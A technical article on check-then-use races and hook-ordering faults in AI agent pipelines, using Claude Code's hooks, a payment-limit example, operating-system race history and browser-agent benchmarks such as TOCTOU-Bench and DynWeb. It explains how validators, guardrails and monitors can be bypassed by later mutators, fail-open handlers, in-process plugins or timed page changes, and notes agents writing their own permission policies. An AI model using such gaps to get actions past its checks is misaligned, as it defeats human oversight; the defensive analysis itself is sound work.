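# Check-then-use races and hook ordering in extensible AI request pipelines

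## Extensions, hooks and checks in an AI request pipeline

An AI request pipeline is the series of steps that software carries out between a person's prompt and the resulting answer or action. The language model at its centre only turns text into more text by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's tools, keeps the state of the conversation and controls what goes into the model and what comes out. Many harnesses also accept extensions, or plugins, which are code added by someone other than the application's maker. The harness calls this code at hooks, which are named points in the handling of a request.

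Extensions do two jobs that matter here. A validator accepts or rejects a request without changing it, while a mutator returns a changed request. Either can also be a step built in by the application's maker. Each job is harmless enough on its own, but problems arise when a pipeline has both, because a validator's check covers only the version of the request it received.

The example here is Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 hooks, most of them for housekeeping such as starting a session or switching models. The code that runs at a hook, called the handler, can be a shell command, a web service, a tool on an outside server, a question to a Claude model, or a subagent (a second agent that can read files before it answers). Six hooks are enough to follow a single request from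 start to finish.

| Hook | What a handler reads | What it can rewrite | What it can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UserPromptSubmit | The prompt | Nothing, though it can add text beside the prompt | The prompt |
| PreToolUse | The tool's name and arguments | The arguments | The tool call |
| PermissionRequest | The tool's name and arguments | The arguments, if it also grants permission | The tool call |
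| PostToolUse | The arguments and the result | The result, as the model sees it | Nothing the tool has already done |
| MessageDisplay | The model's answer | The text on the screen | Nothing |
| Stop | The final message | Nothing | The end of the turn |

### One request, step by step

Claude Code calls the UserPromptSubmit hook before the model sees the user's prompt. Handlers for this hook can't replace the prompt, so a validator that checks a request to pay a 95-euro invoice can rely on the user's words staying the same. However, the model also receives any text the handlers add, and because they run in parallel, the validator may approve the prompt without having seen a paragraph that another extension added. A handler can block the prompt from reaching the model, but the text can still end up in the session's transcript file on disk.

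The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool for the harness to run and gives its arguments. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an open-source harness, describes how early systems listed tools in ordinary language inside the prompt and relied on the model to format its requests correctly. Later interfaces declare each tool as a typed schema, so programs, including extensions, can parse the call reliably. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface through which a harness can offer the model tools hosted on outside servers, and a payment tool would probably be provided this way. The tool's result goes back to the model as new input and the cycle repeats, so one prompt can lead to many tool calls, each of which passes through the tool hooks separately.

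PreToolUse matters most for safety because it runs after the model has written the arguments and before the tool runs. A handler can return "allow", "deny", "ask" (put the question to the user) or "defer" (pause so a surrounding program can collect an answer). It can also return a new set of arguments, which replaces the old set entirely, so validators and mutators use the same hook. Claude Code waits for all the handlers to finish and applies the strictest decision, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. A handler that finishes without printing anything has made no decision, and the call goes on to the normal permission checks.

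A handler that crashes or times out usually has the same effect as a silent one. Claude Code lets the action proceed by default, which is called failing open. Anthropic provides a setting that makes command and web-service handlers fail closed instead, so that a broken check stops the request.

Much of what people install at this hook is called a guardrail, an automatic check that compares a prompt, a tool call or an output with a rule and blocks whatever breaks it. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a small example, a script that blocks any shell command containing a forced recursive delete. A policy service makes the same kind of decision on a separate server, where many applications can share one set of rules. In Claude Code, a web-service handler can use such a service by posting the tool call to the server and reading the decision from the reply. The server has to put its refusal in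 the body of a successful reply, because an error status alone doesn't block the call.

Human approval, in which the harness shows a person the call and waits for a yes or no, comes after PreToolUse. Claude Code first applies the permission rules in its settings to the arguments that the handlers returned, not the ones the model wrote. A handler's "allow" can skip the question to the user, but it can't override a rule that denies the call. If the call needs permission, the PermissionRequest hook runs, and a handler can answer in the user's place. The handler can also rewrite the arguments once more, and Claude Code then checks the new version against its deny and ask rules again.

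In Anthropic's documentation, the guide says PermissionRequest handlers don't run in non-interactive sessions, but the reference says they do for background subagents. Either way, PreToolUse is safer for a validator that must see every tool call, and the guide recommends it for automated permission decisions.

In many sessions, no person answers most of these questions. Claude Code's auto mode gives the job to a separate classifier model, and Anthropic has made it the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. The classifier reviews the arguments that the main model wrote. Anthropic warns that if a PreToolUse handler then returns different arguments without a decision, Claude Code can deny the call, because what would run is no longer what the classifier reviewed. The main model can issue the changed call again so that the classifier reviews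 it, and if it repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, Claude Code ignores any further changes by the handler. In terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic, handlers that run as shell commands can normally change calls to the shell and file-editing tools without this denial, but the exemption doesn't cover a payment tool provided over MCP.

A PostToolUse handler runs after the tool and sees both the arguments and the result. It can replace the result before the model reads it, for example to remove a customer's account number from the conversation. Telemetry still records the original result, because it captures the result before the handler runs. A validator at this hook can report a violation and affect what the model does next, but it can't undo a payment the tool has already made.

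MessageDisplay handles the answer before it reaches the user. A handler there can remove a password from the screen, but the original text remains in the transcript and in the model's context. If the handler fails, the user sees the original too. Stop runs last, when the model has finished responding. A Stop handler can refuse to let the turn end and give a reason, which the model receives as its next instruction. After eight consecutive refusals, Claude Code by default overrides the handler and ends the turn.

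### The payment example

To see how a check and a change can get in each other's way, take the invoice again, with invented figures. The payment tool has a limit of 100 dollars. A validator enforces it by comparing the amount in the tool call with 100. A currency plugin converts foreign amounts into dollars, at a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, so that 95 euros become

95 × 1.10 = 104.50 dollars.

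If the validator runs before the conversion, it compares 95 with 100 and accepts the request, and the tool pays out 104.50 dollars. If it runs after the conversion, it compares 104.50 with 100 and rejects the request. The two cases differ only in the order in which the validator and the conversion run.

The validator arguably should have checked the currency, and refusing every amount not already in dollars would handle this plugin. But its author may have written it when the tool accepted only dollars, and could not have known which mutators other people would install later. A plugin that added a service fee or a tip would cause the same failure even if every amount were in dollars.

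In Claude Code, handlers can come from an organisation's central policy, the user's own settings, a project's repository or a plugin, and Claude Code merges these lists instead of letting one replace another. The company's finance department could supply the validator and an employee could install the currency plugin, and neither would have reason to test the two together. If both ran on PreToolUse, the validator would receive 95, because handlers there start in parallel with the arguments that the model wrote.

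### Three kinds of extension

The currency plugin's author acted in good faith. The plugin converts correctly, and the damage came from an effect on somebody else's check that the author hadn't foreseen. For an extension like this, arranging the pipeline properly is enough, for instance by running the check after the conversion, because the author has no interest in getting around the arrangement.

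A malicious extension does have that interest, so it matters a good deal where its code runs. A shell-command handler in Claude Code runs in its own process. It receives a description of the event as input and returns its response through its output and exit code, so it can change the request only through a field that the harness reads and can ignore. The harness can therefore check the returned arguments again, or refuse to accept changes after a certain point.

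The separate process does not sandbox command handlers, however. They run with the full permissions of the user's account, and Anthropic warns that they can modify or delete any file the account can reach. Those files may include ones that a check depends on, so an extension could undermine even careful checks on a request without changing the request itself. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, similarly criticizes Claude Code plugins in general for getting access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables with no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing.

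The hardest case is a malicious extension inside the harness's own process. Claude Code has a type of plugin called a mod, made of JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls in its own process. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, a mod can "observe, rewrite, or answer tool calls, prompts, and turns". Ordinary handlers can't replace the prompt, but a mod can. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users connect to their email, calendars and files, works similarly. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes in-process extension points where a plugin can inspect or change tool calls, the flow of messages and the installation of other software. Letta's *Mods* is the most explicit of these documents about what the design implies, describing mods for the agent Letta Code as "fully trusted code" that runs in its process. These mods can add permission policies as well as event hooks, and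 Letta encourages users to have the agent write them, so an extension may be written by the model whose calls the policies are meant to control.

Code running in the same process as the harness may be able to change the harness's copy of a request, or the check itself, without going through any field that the harness inspects. This limits what protection inside that process can achieve.

These distinctions apply to individual pieces of running code, but a user can install several kinds at once. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, a Claude Code plugin can bundle slash commands, subagents, MCP servers and hooks. One download can therefore put a remote tool, a separate process and, with a mod, in-process code on the same machine. An honest extension can also become malicious later. Kapner points out that whoever installs a plugin trusts the developer's whole release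 process, and a compromise anywhere in that process reaches every machine that installs or updates the plugin. Vetting one version of the currency plugin therefore doesn't cover later versions.

### Four ways for a check to fail

In a check-then-use race, also known as TOCTOU (time of check to time of use), something can change the payment after the validator reads it and before the tool uses it, so the result depends on timing. In an ordering fault, the validator runs before a change it should have checked, as with the 95 euros, and the payment goes wrong regardless of timing. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that reach the check. A pipeline loses coverage when a payment takes a route where nothing calls the validator. Binding makes a decision valid for only one exact call. When it breaks, a user's approval of one payment lets a different payment through.

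## Check-then-use races, from file systems to AI agents

Suppose the payment tool accepts a supplier's name instead of an account number, and looks up the number in a shared address book. A validator receives a call to pay Acme 80 dollars, looks up Acme, finds an account on the company's approved list and accepts the call. A moment later, the payment tool looks up Acme again. If somebody changes Acme's entry between the two lookups, the money goes to an account that nobody approved, even though the tool call has not changed.

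This payment goes wrong only if the edit happens in the gap, whereas the currency conversion defeats the validator on every run. Programmers call this kind of flaw a race because it depends on timing.

### A definition

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of AI agents that operate web browsers, give a compact definition. Let s_c be the state of the world at check time and s_u the state at use time. Write Bind(a, s) for the concrete thing that an action a refers to in state s. In the example, a is "pay Acme 80 dollars" and Bind(a, s) is Acme's account number. A fault occurs when

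s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Between the check and the use, the action stays the same and only the thing it refers to changes. This interval is called the window.

The first half of the condition is strictly redundant, because the same action in the same state always refers to the same thing. It's still worth including because it's much easier to test than the second half. A program can often tell that something has changed, but to tell whether the change affected this particular action, it has to know everything the reference passes through. A defence can avoid this problem by stopping whenever anything changes, but then an edit to another supplier's entry would also block the payment to Acme.

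### File names and file descriptors

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the idea of check-then-use races to two research projects on operating-system security that reported in 1976 and 1978. They study a common pattern in Unix programs. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges, often an administrator's, no matter who starts them. When such a program saves a file for an ordinary user, it should write only where that user has permission to write.

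The usual code makes two requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. The first, access, checks whether the user may write to the file with a certain name. The second, open, opens the file with that name. Each request is atomic, meaning nothing else can happen halfway through it, but the pair is not. If the name starts referring to a different file between the two requests, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the code that saved a session to a log file.

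A Unix program can refer to a file by path name or by file descriptor, and only path names allow the race. The kernel follows a path name through the directories each time the program uses it, so if a program checks a path name and then uses it again, someone may be able to redirect it to another file in between. A file descriptor is a number that the kernel gives a program for a file it has opened, and it stays attached to that file. A program can therefore prevent the redirection by opening the path name once and doing everything else, including the check, through the descriptor.

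Bishop and Dilger split an exploitable flaw into two conditions. The programming condition is that the code contains a check followed by a use that depends on it. The environmental condition is that somebody untrusted can change what the name refers to in the meantime. For a path the second condition has an exact form. Let w(I, x) be true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside directories d₁ to dₙ,

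w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) or w(I, d₂) or … or w(I, dₙ) or w(I, f).

One badly protected directory anywhere along the path is therefore enough for an attack. Similarly, if the address book copies Acme's account number from a spreadsheet, anyone who can edit the address book or the spreadsheet can redirect the payment.

Bishop and Dilger also built a simple tool that searches source code for the programming condition. It reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls in version 8.6.10 of the mail program sendmail, and when Bishop and Dilger examined them by hand, five turned out to be real. One let a user change the permissions on somebody else's protected file. Sendmail 8.7 fixed that flaw on systems that have a call for changing permissions through a descriptor. Bishop and Dilger used a general theorem about what programs can decide about other programs to show that no tool of this kind can be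 perfect, so even a search that finds races can't certify that none remain.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that without a change to the kernel, more careful checking can't protect a program if three assumptions hold: permission checks must go by path name, no single call can both check a file and return a stable reference to it, and the attacker can win any race. The attacker can then make every check reach the permitted file and every other call reach the forbidden one, so the program never detects an inconsistency, however many checks it adds. Dean and Hu point out that the argument applies well beyond files. Looking up Acme ten times before paying wouldn't help against someone who can choose the moment of each edit.

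They then dropped the third assumption and treated each race as a matter of chance. Their measurements on ordinary code gave some support for this:

| Machine | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One processor, Linux | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| One processor, FreeBSD | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| One processor, early-1990s Sun workstation | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| Two processors, Solaris | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

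Dean and Hu explain that a single processor runs one program for tens of milliseconds before switching to another. As processors got faster, both calls more often fitted within one turn. A second processor brings the danger back because the attacker's program can run at the same time as the victim's.

Their defence repeats the check and the opening k more times and confirms each time that the file is the same. An attacker must then win at least 2k + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning them all is about p^(2k+1). With p = 0.1 and k = 7, that is 0.1¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

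A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the defence. Their reply, also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, described an attack that succeeded with very high probability, and they broke a stronger randomized version as well. The defence's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on p, the attacker's chance of winning a single race, staying small in every round. Since the attack nearly always won all the races, p must have been close to 1. Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs should never use the access call.

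### Wrappers around system calls

The closest precedent for a hook on tool calls is the system-call wrapper. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file or connect to a network address. A wrapper intercepts these requests and applies a security policy without changing the kernel's own code. Wrappers were popular in research systems and commercial antivirus products because they let someone other than the system's maker add a check, which is also why hooks are popular now.

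In one of the toolkits that Watson examined in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), a precondition hook runs before the kernel gets a system call and can inspect or replace the arguments. A postcondition hook runs before the result goes back to the program and can log or change it. Claude Code's PreToolUse and PostToolUse hooks run at the same points around a tool call and do much the same things.

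Garfinkel (2003) reported in *Traps and Pitfalls* what went wrong over several rewrites of Janus, a wrapper-based tool. When a confined program makes a sensitive system call, a small kernel module stops the call and puts the calling process to sleep. A separate policy program reads the call's details and decides whether to allow it. The kernel then either carries out the call or returns an error.

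Janus put the calling process to sleep while it checked a call, but parts of the request could still change. Numbers in the call were safe because the kernel copies them immediately. File names and network addresses are too long for that, so the call contains only a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the text begins. Janus would read the text there to check it, and the kernel would later read it again to carry out the call. Between the two readings, other processes or threads that shared the caller's memory were still running and could change the text.

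Programmers call this pattern a double fetch. It also occurs inside kernels, when one routine reads a value from a program's memory to validate it and then reads the same memory again to use it. In a wrapper, the two reads happen in different pieces of software, often written by different people, and neither piece looks wrong by itself.

In Garfinkel's remedy, the kernel module copied the call's arguments into kernel memory once, as soon as it intercepted the call, and both the policy program and the kernel then used that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had under 2,000 lines, and it was easy to verify because confined programs can't write to kernel memory.

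Copying a file name doesn't stop another process from changing which file the name leads to, though. Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent races over symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. Each attempt forbade more operations than the one before, but each left some way around the rule. Converting a name into its full, unambiguous form before the check didn't solve the problem either, because another process could still change what the full name led to. Janus didn't support programs with several threads.

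Watson tested three wrapper systems and distinguished two kinds of race, both of which had affected Janus. In a syntactic race, the literal value of an argument changes after the wrapper copies it and before the kernel does. In a semantic race, the value stays the same but its meaning changes, as when a file name comes to refer to another file. Having the wrapper and the kernel share a single copy prevents only syntactic races.

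Races also affected wrappers that logged or replaced arguments. An audit log could record one command while the kernel ran another. When a wrapper replaced a dangerous argument with a safe one, the program could change it again before the kernel read it. Of the 23 wrappers that came with one toolkit and applied to Unix systems, 16 had at least one vulnerability of this kind, whether in checking, logging or replacing arguments. Validators, telemetry and mutators are the counterparts of these wrappers in an AI pipeline.

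The attacks succeeded every time, whether the window was short or long. In the toolkit that ran entirely inside the kernel, the windows were often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles long, which is under 5 microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. In a system that consulted an outside policy program, they exceeded 100,000 cycles, or about 31 microseconds.

Wrappers were appealing partly because they looked like what security theorists call a reference monitor, a component that rules on every access to a resource. The classic requirements for a reference monitor are that it is tamper-proof, checks every request, and is small enough to analyse fully. A wrapper appears to meet all three, but it fails because the kernel can act on a different version of the request from the one the wrapper checked.

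Watson found the available fixes unsatisfactory. Making the memory read-only during a call could disrupt legitimate programs that had other data in the same area, and one implementation had security flaws of its own. Keeping a single cached copy for both wrapper and kernel slowed the system down, because the kernel had to copy and store every such argument. Watson preferred to move the check into the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the object, and run it while a lock prevents changes. In a blog post about the work, Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson called wrappers a bad idea unless one is willing to rebuild the operating system to pass complete messages.

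Linux developers argued over the same question in 2009, when one of them proposed a filter on system calls. Ingo Molnar said such a filter would be safe because it would look only at the arguments themselves, which other threads can't change. In a reply on the kernel mailing list, Morris (2009) called interception "an inherently racy and limited mechanism". Morris preferred Linux Security Modules, a framework whose hooks run after the kernel has copied the arguments and while it holds the necessary locks.

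Linux uses both approaches, for different jobs. Its current filters can't follow pointers, according to the kernel's documentation, *seccomp filter*. They can check a number in the call but not the file name that a pointer leads to, which rules out many useful policies but makes the filters immune to this race. A later feature lets a supervising program pause a call, examine the text behind the pointers and tell the kernel to continue. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions", because the arguments can change while the call waits for the answer.

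Developers still make this mistake. Dileo (2021) reported in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* that an insecure coding pattern and related problems came up frequently during a couple of years of auditing Linux monitoring tools.

### From system calls to tool calls

Three practices from operating-system work carry over to hooks: referring to the object itself instead of its name, copying the request once and having every component use that copy, and checking at the point of use. For the payment to Acme, this would mean putting the account number in the call, giving the validator and the payment tool the same copy of the call, and having the payment service enforce the limit as it moves the money.

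Harnesses and kernels already do different parts of this. Claude Code's shell-command handlers run outside the harness's process, so syntactic races like those Watson found would mostly require code inside that process, such as a mod. Semantic races don't need such access, because tool calls refer to files, web pages, chat channels and customer records by name or address. When a validator approves running a script, it approves only the path, and the script's contents can still change before the shell reads them. For most hooks, the remaining problem is therefore probably semantic races, which copying the arguments doesn't prevent.

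Agents also add a delay that operating systems didn't have. The check is often the model's reading of an email or web page, and the model may then take several seconds to choose an action.

### Gaps between two tool calls

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that read something with one tool call and act on it with a later one. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, takes tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the tasks designed for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) and those that need only one tool call, which left 66 tasks.

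They labelled each task by hand, counting it as vulnerable if an early call read some state, a later call assumed that the state hadn't changed, and the state could change in between. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The definition is broad, since nearly any useful task involves looking something up and then acting on it. The labels record opportunities for a race, and the study didn't measure how often an attacker could exploit one.

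The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model well behind current ones. Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, each at a different stage of the agent's work.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent plans. For example, "Check if the file exists, then open it" becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, though it made no safe task vulnerable. The effect was probably small because rewording a request can't combine reading and writing if the agent has only a separate tool for each.

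The second defence tries to detect dangerous sequences automatically. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and labels the pairs that could form a check and a use. At run time, a monitor follows the agent's calls and intervenes when a labelled pair appears. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions that come with the tasks, but only 14% in the plans the agent produced. The AUC, a summary score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for the reference solutions and 0.57 for the agent's plans.

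Lilienthal and Hong attribute the weak result to missing context, since the labels depend only on what the tools do in general. In one of their examples, an agent read a page on one website and then posted the hobbies it had collected to another. The monitor flagged the pair because one tool gets web pages and the other posts them, although the two calls concerned different sites. A newer model might label pairs better, but its labels would still not take the task into account.

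Tool fusing, the third defence, replaces a labelled pair with a single tool that performs both steps. In the Slack environment, the only one where fusing was timed separately, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer runs between them.

This looks like the best of the three results, but the paper's example runs make it unclear which gap got shorter. In one run, the agent lists the Slack channels, reads the messages, and decides where to post a reply. The monitor substitutes a fused tool only when the agent tries to post. This tool lists the channels again and posts immediately, but the agent has already chosen the channel based on what it read earlier. The second listing therefore protects nothing unless the fused tool compares the new list with the old one, and the logs show no such comparison.

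With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor catches 14% of vulnerable plans, which is about eight of the 55, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, neither figure includes most of the vulnerable runs, and the drop to 8% amounts to about three runs. The study gives much stronger evidence that check-then-use sequences are common in agents' work than that any of the defences are effective.

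### Gaps inside a single click

Jiang and colleagues looked at a shorter sequence, in which an agent observes a web page, plans one action and carries it out. Planning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, during which the page can change. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area where the agent is about to click. The attacker in this study controls only a web page that the agent visits, not the agent, the model or the browser.

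Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine purpose-built pages with changes on a fixed schedule, and they added five cases on real websites. The changes fall into three kinds:

- Changes to the interface put a different item where the target was, such as a subscription box over a link.
- Changes to data leave the button in place but alter what it means. In one case a ticket rises from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent has decided to buy, and the user's limit is 600.
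- Expiring states make a step invalid after a short time, as with a one-time password.

They ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| Kind of change | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed every case | Agents that failed no case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Data | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Expiring state | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case. Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use withstood the interface changes. These three identify a button through the page's internal structure, while the other seven click at screen coordinates. How an agent acts matters more than what it reads, since Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed all 14 cases.

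Coordinates are like path names, and references to elements are like file descriptors. If the intended button has moved, the reference still points to it, and if the button is gone, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. But a stable reference doesn't help when the object itself changes. If the ticket price changes to 700 dollars, the reference still points to the same button. Bishop and Dilger made the same distinction for files, between a change in which file a name refers to and a change in the file's contents.

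Some of the cases are weaker evidence of a security problem than others. In two of the real-site cases, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and it fails if the price on the page has changed by the time it answers. A person reading a price aloud could fail in the same way. The expired password case doesn't fit the definition very well either, since the action still refers to the same password, which has stopped working. The buying and bidding cases show the danger much more directly, and all ten agents failed them.

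Jiang and colleagues propose pre-execution validation as a defence. When the agent observes the page, a monitor starts recording changes to the page's structure, text or layout, except purely cosmetic ones. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent abandons the action and alerts the user.

They built this defence into one of the ten agents, OpenAI's sample app for computer use, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed every case without the defence and none with it, and the defence added less than 0.05 seconds per action. Merely warning the model in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. Prompt rewriting had similarly done little for Lilienthal and Hong.

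The drop from 100% to 0% is impressive, but the test favoured the monitor. The monitor checks only whether the page has changed, which is the easy half of the definition, not whether the change matters to the action. Every test case included a change, so stopping on any change was always right. Ordinary websites update advertisements and widgets all the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these updates can cause needless pauses, but they don't report how often that happens or how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

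The monitor also detects only changes that reach the page. If a shop raises the price on its server and the browser doesn't show the new price until after the purchase, the monitor can't detect the change in time.

### How much a shorter gap helps

The fused tools still leave a gap of 0.07 seconds, and pre-execution validation leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the record and the click. Whether these gaps are short enough depends on where the changes come from.

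Suppose that unrelated changes to the data arrive at random, once a minute on average, for example because colleagues are editing the same address book. The chance that at least one lands in a gap of t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/60).

For a gap of 1.70 seconds this is 2.8%, and for 0.07 seconds it is 0.12%. The same formula gives the other figures in this table, with an invented one-minute wait for human approval as a comparison:

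| Gap | Length | Chance of a change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for a person's approval | 60 s | 63% |
| A browser agent's planning time | 10 s | 15% |
| Two separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 2.8% |
| After pre-execution validation | 0.13 s | 0.22% |
| Inside a fused tool | 0.07 s | 0.12% |

These improvements help with accidental changes. An office agent that makes 1,000 such pairs of calls would encounter a change about 28 times with the longer gap and about once with the shorter one. Many of those changes would be harmless because they'd affect some other entry.

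The formula assumes that changes happen independently of the check, but an attacker can time a change to follow it. If the attacker can tell when the check has happened, the average rate of changes becomes irrelevant, and success depends on whether the gap is long enough for the attacker's program to act. Watson's results suggest that a very short gap can be enough, since the attacks never failed even though the windows in the kernel-based toolkit lasted less than 5 microseconds. A gap of 0.07 seconds is about 15,000 times as long.

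The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Watson's attacking programs ran on the same machine as the wrapper and shared memory with the program making the call. A web page can observe much less about the agent visiting it. Jiang and colleagues rely on this, arguing that planning time varies unpredictably and that the page can't observe it. If planning is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 15 seconds, a single blindly timed change has at most a 2.6% chance (0.13 ÷ 5) of hitting a 0.13-second gap. In their stress test, two different blind strategies succeeded even less often, with two and three successes in 1,000 attempts.

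Those figures are reassuring as long as the attacker is blind to the agent's timing. Dean and Hu's defence also depended on attackers being unable to time changes reliably, and it failed when Borisov and colleagues found a way to do so. Nobody has shown that pre-execution validation fails in the same way, but a test with two blind strategies can't rule it out. An extension running on the user's own machine could know far more about the agent's timing than a web page does.

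A blind attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Repeated attempts are conspicuous, because the defence stops the agent and alerts the user when a change comes too early. A person would probably give up on a page long before the thousandth alert, but an unattended agent that retried automatically would continue.

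Removing the gap between check and use is more dependable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action together with a condition, such as the button's identity and a fingerprint of its important attributes. The browser would test the condition and perform the action as one indivisible step, or reject the action and signal the agent to inspect the page again. Browsers had no general mechanism of this kind when the study appeared in March 2026.

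## Ordering faults: changes made after the check has run

Shortening the gap between check and use makes the race over Acme's account number harder to win, but it doesn't fix the fault with the 95-euro invoice, because the validator still approves the invoice before the currency plugin converts it.

Let x be the request, V the validator's test and m a change made after the test. The fault is that the pipeline tests x but carries out m(x), so V(m(x)) can be false even when V(x) is true.

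Programmers often prevent races with a lock, which stops other programs from accessing data until the holder has finished with it. A lock can't prevent an ordering fault, because the change comes from inside the pipeline. Even if the harness locked the invoice from the moment the validator reads it until the money moves, the currency plugin would still change the amount, because the harness itself calls the plugin during that time.

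Ordering faults are easier to reproduce than races, because the same request with the same extensions and settings produces the same wrong payment. Mutators that use a language model for rewriting are a partial exception, since the model's output may differ each time.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists ordering faults separately from check-then-use races. Its broadest relevant entry, CWE-696, covers software that performs related steps in the wrong order. CWE-179 narrows this to validating input before a protective step modifies it. CWE-180 covers validating input before converting it to canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, and CWE-181 covers validating input before a filter changes it.

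The currency plugin belongs under the broad entry because converting money isn't a safeguard. In the narrower entries, the later step is usually a safeguard too, so adding one safeguard can undo another.

### Canonical forms

Canonical forms matter because the same file or model can have several names. Claude Code expands relative paths and home-directory shortcuts for the file tools before any handler runs. A validator that protects a folder therefore receives the full path, however the model wrote it.

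This helps only if the validator is written for that form. On Windows the full path contains backslashes, so a validator that looks for forward slashes never finds a match and the call goes ahead. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in one of its example handlers, which stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing .env files (where programs often keep passwords and keys) but doesn't work on Windows paths.

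Claude Code applies some permission rules before it normalizes the values they check. A rule that denies a parameter value matches only the literal text, so a rule against the model name "opus" doesn't match the same model's full identifier. Anthropic documents this, and an administrator can add a second rule for the full identifier.

When Claude Code compares a shell command with deny and ask rules, it ignores any variable assignment in front of the command. For allow rules, it ignores only certain assignments that Anthropic considers safe. This difference makes sense because an allow rule that matches too much lets through a command that should have been stopped, while a deny rule that matches too much only causes an interruption.

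### When a later change is harmless

Many changes after a check do no damage. A mutator m is harmless to a validator V if

V(x) implies V(m(x)) for every request x.

Whatever passes the check then still passes after the change, and the mutator preserves the check.

The currency plugin fails this test. With a limit of 100 and a rate of 1.10, every amount from about 90.91 to 100 euros passes the check but exceeds the limit after conversion. These are only about 9% of the amounts the validator accepts. A tester who tried 10, 50 and 150 euros would see two correct payments and one correct refusal, and might conclude that the two extensions work well together.

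The result also depends on the exchange rate. If a unit of the foreign currency is worth less than a dollar, conversion makes the number smaller, so it stays within the limit. The euro was worth slightly less than a dollar for part of 2022, and the same plugin would have been harmless then. A pipeline can therefore develop an ordering fault without anyone changing its code or its order.

If two mutators each preserve a check, running both in either order also preserves it. An installer with three mutators and four validators can therefore examine 12 pairs instead of all 5,040 possible orders of the seven extensions. The pairwise test is stricter than necessary, though. A plugin that converts dollars to cents doesn't preserve the limit check, but it does no harm if another plugin always converts the amount back to dollars.

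Mutators are easiest to clear when they change none of the fields the validator reads. A plugin that adds a reference number to a payment can't affect a check on the amount. The harness still has to confirm that the amount is unchanged, because a Claude Code handler returns the complete set of arguments even when it is meant to change only one.

The condition rules out wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. A plugin that applies a 20-dollar discount preserves the limit, since it only lowers the amount. But a validator that runs before the plugin refuses a 110-dollar invoice that the discount would have reduced to 90. The order makes no difference only if V(x) equals V(m(x)) for every x.

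When the validator is a language model, nobody can show that the condition holds for every request. Tests can find a request that breaks it, but passing them proves little about untested requests.

### Is deleting text always safe?

A redactor that only deletes text, such as names or account numbers, might seem like a harmless mutator because it adds nothing that could be forbidden.

Deleting text after a check has run is safe for some checks. Deletion can't push a message over a length limit or add a forbidden character. In general, a passing result still holds after deletion if every text that deletion could produce from an acceptable text is also acceptable. Most checks on meaning don't meet this condition.

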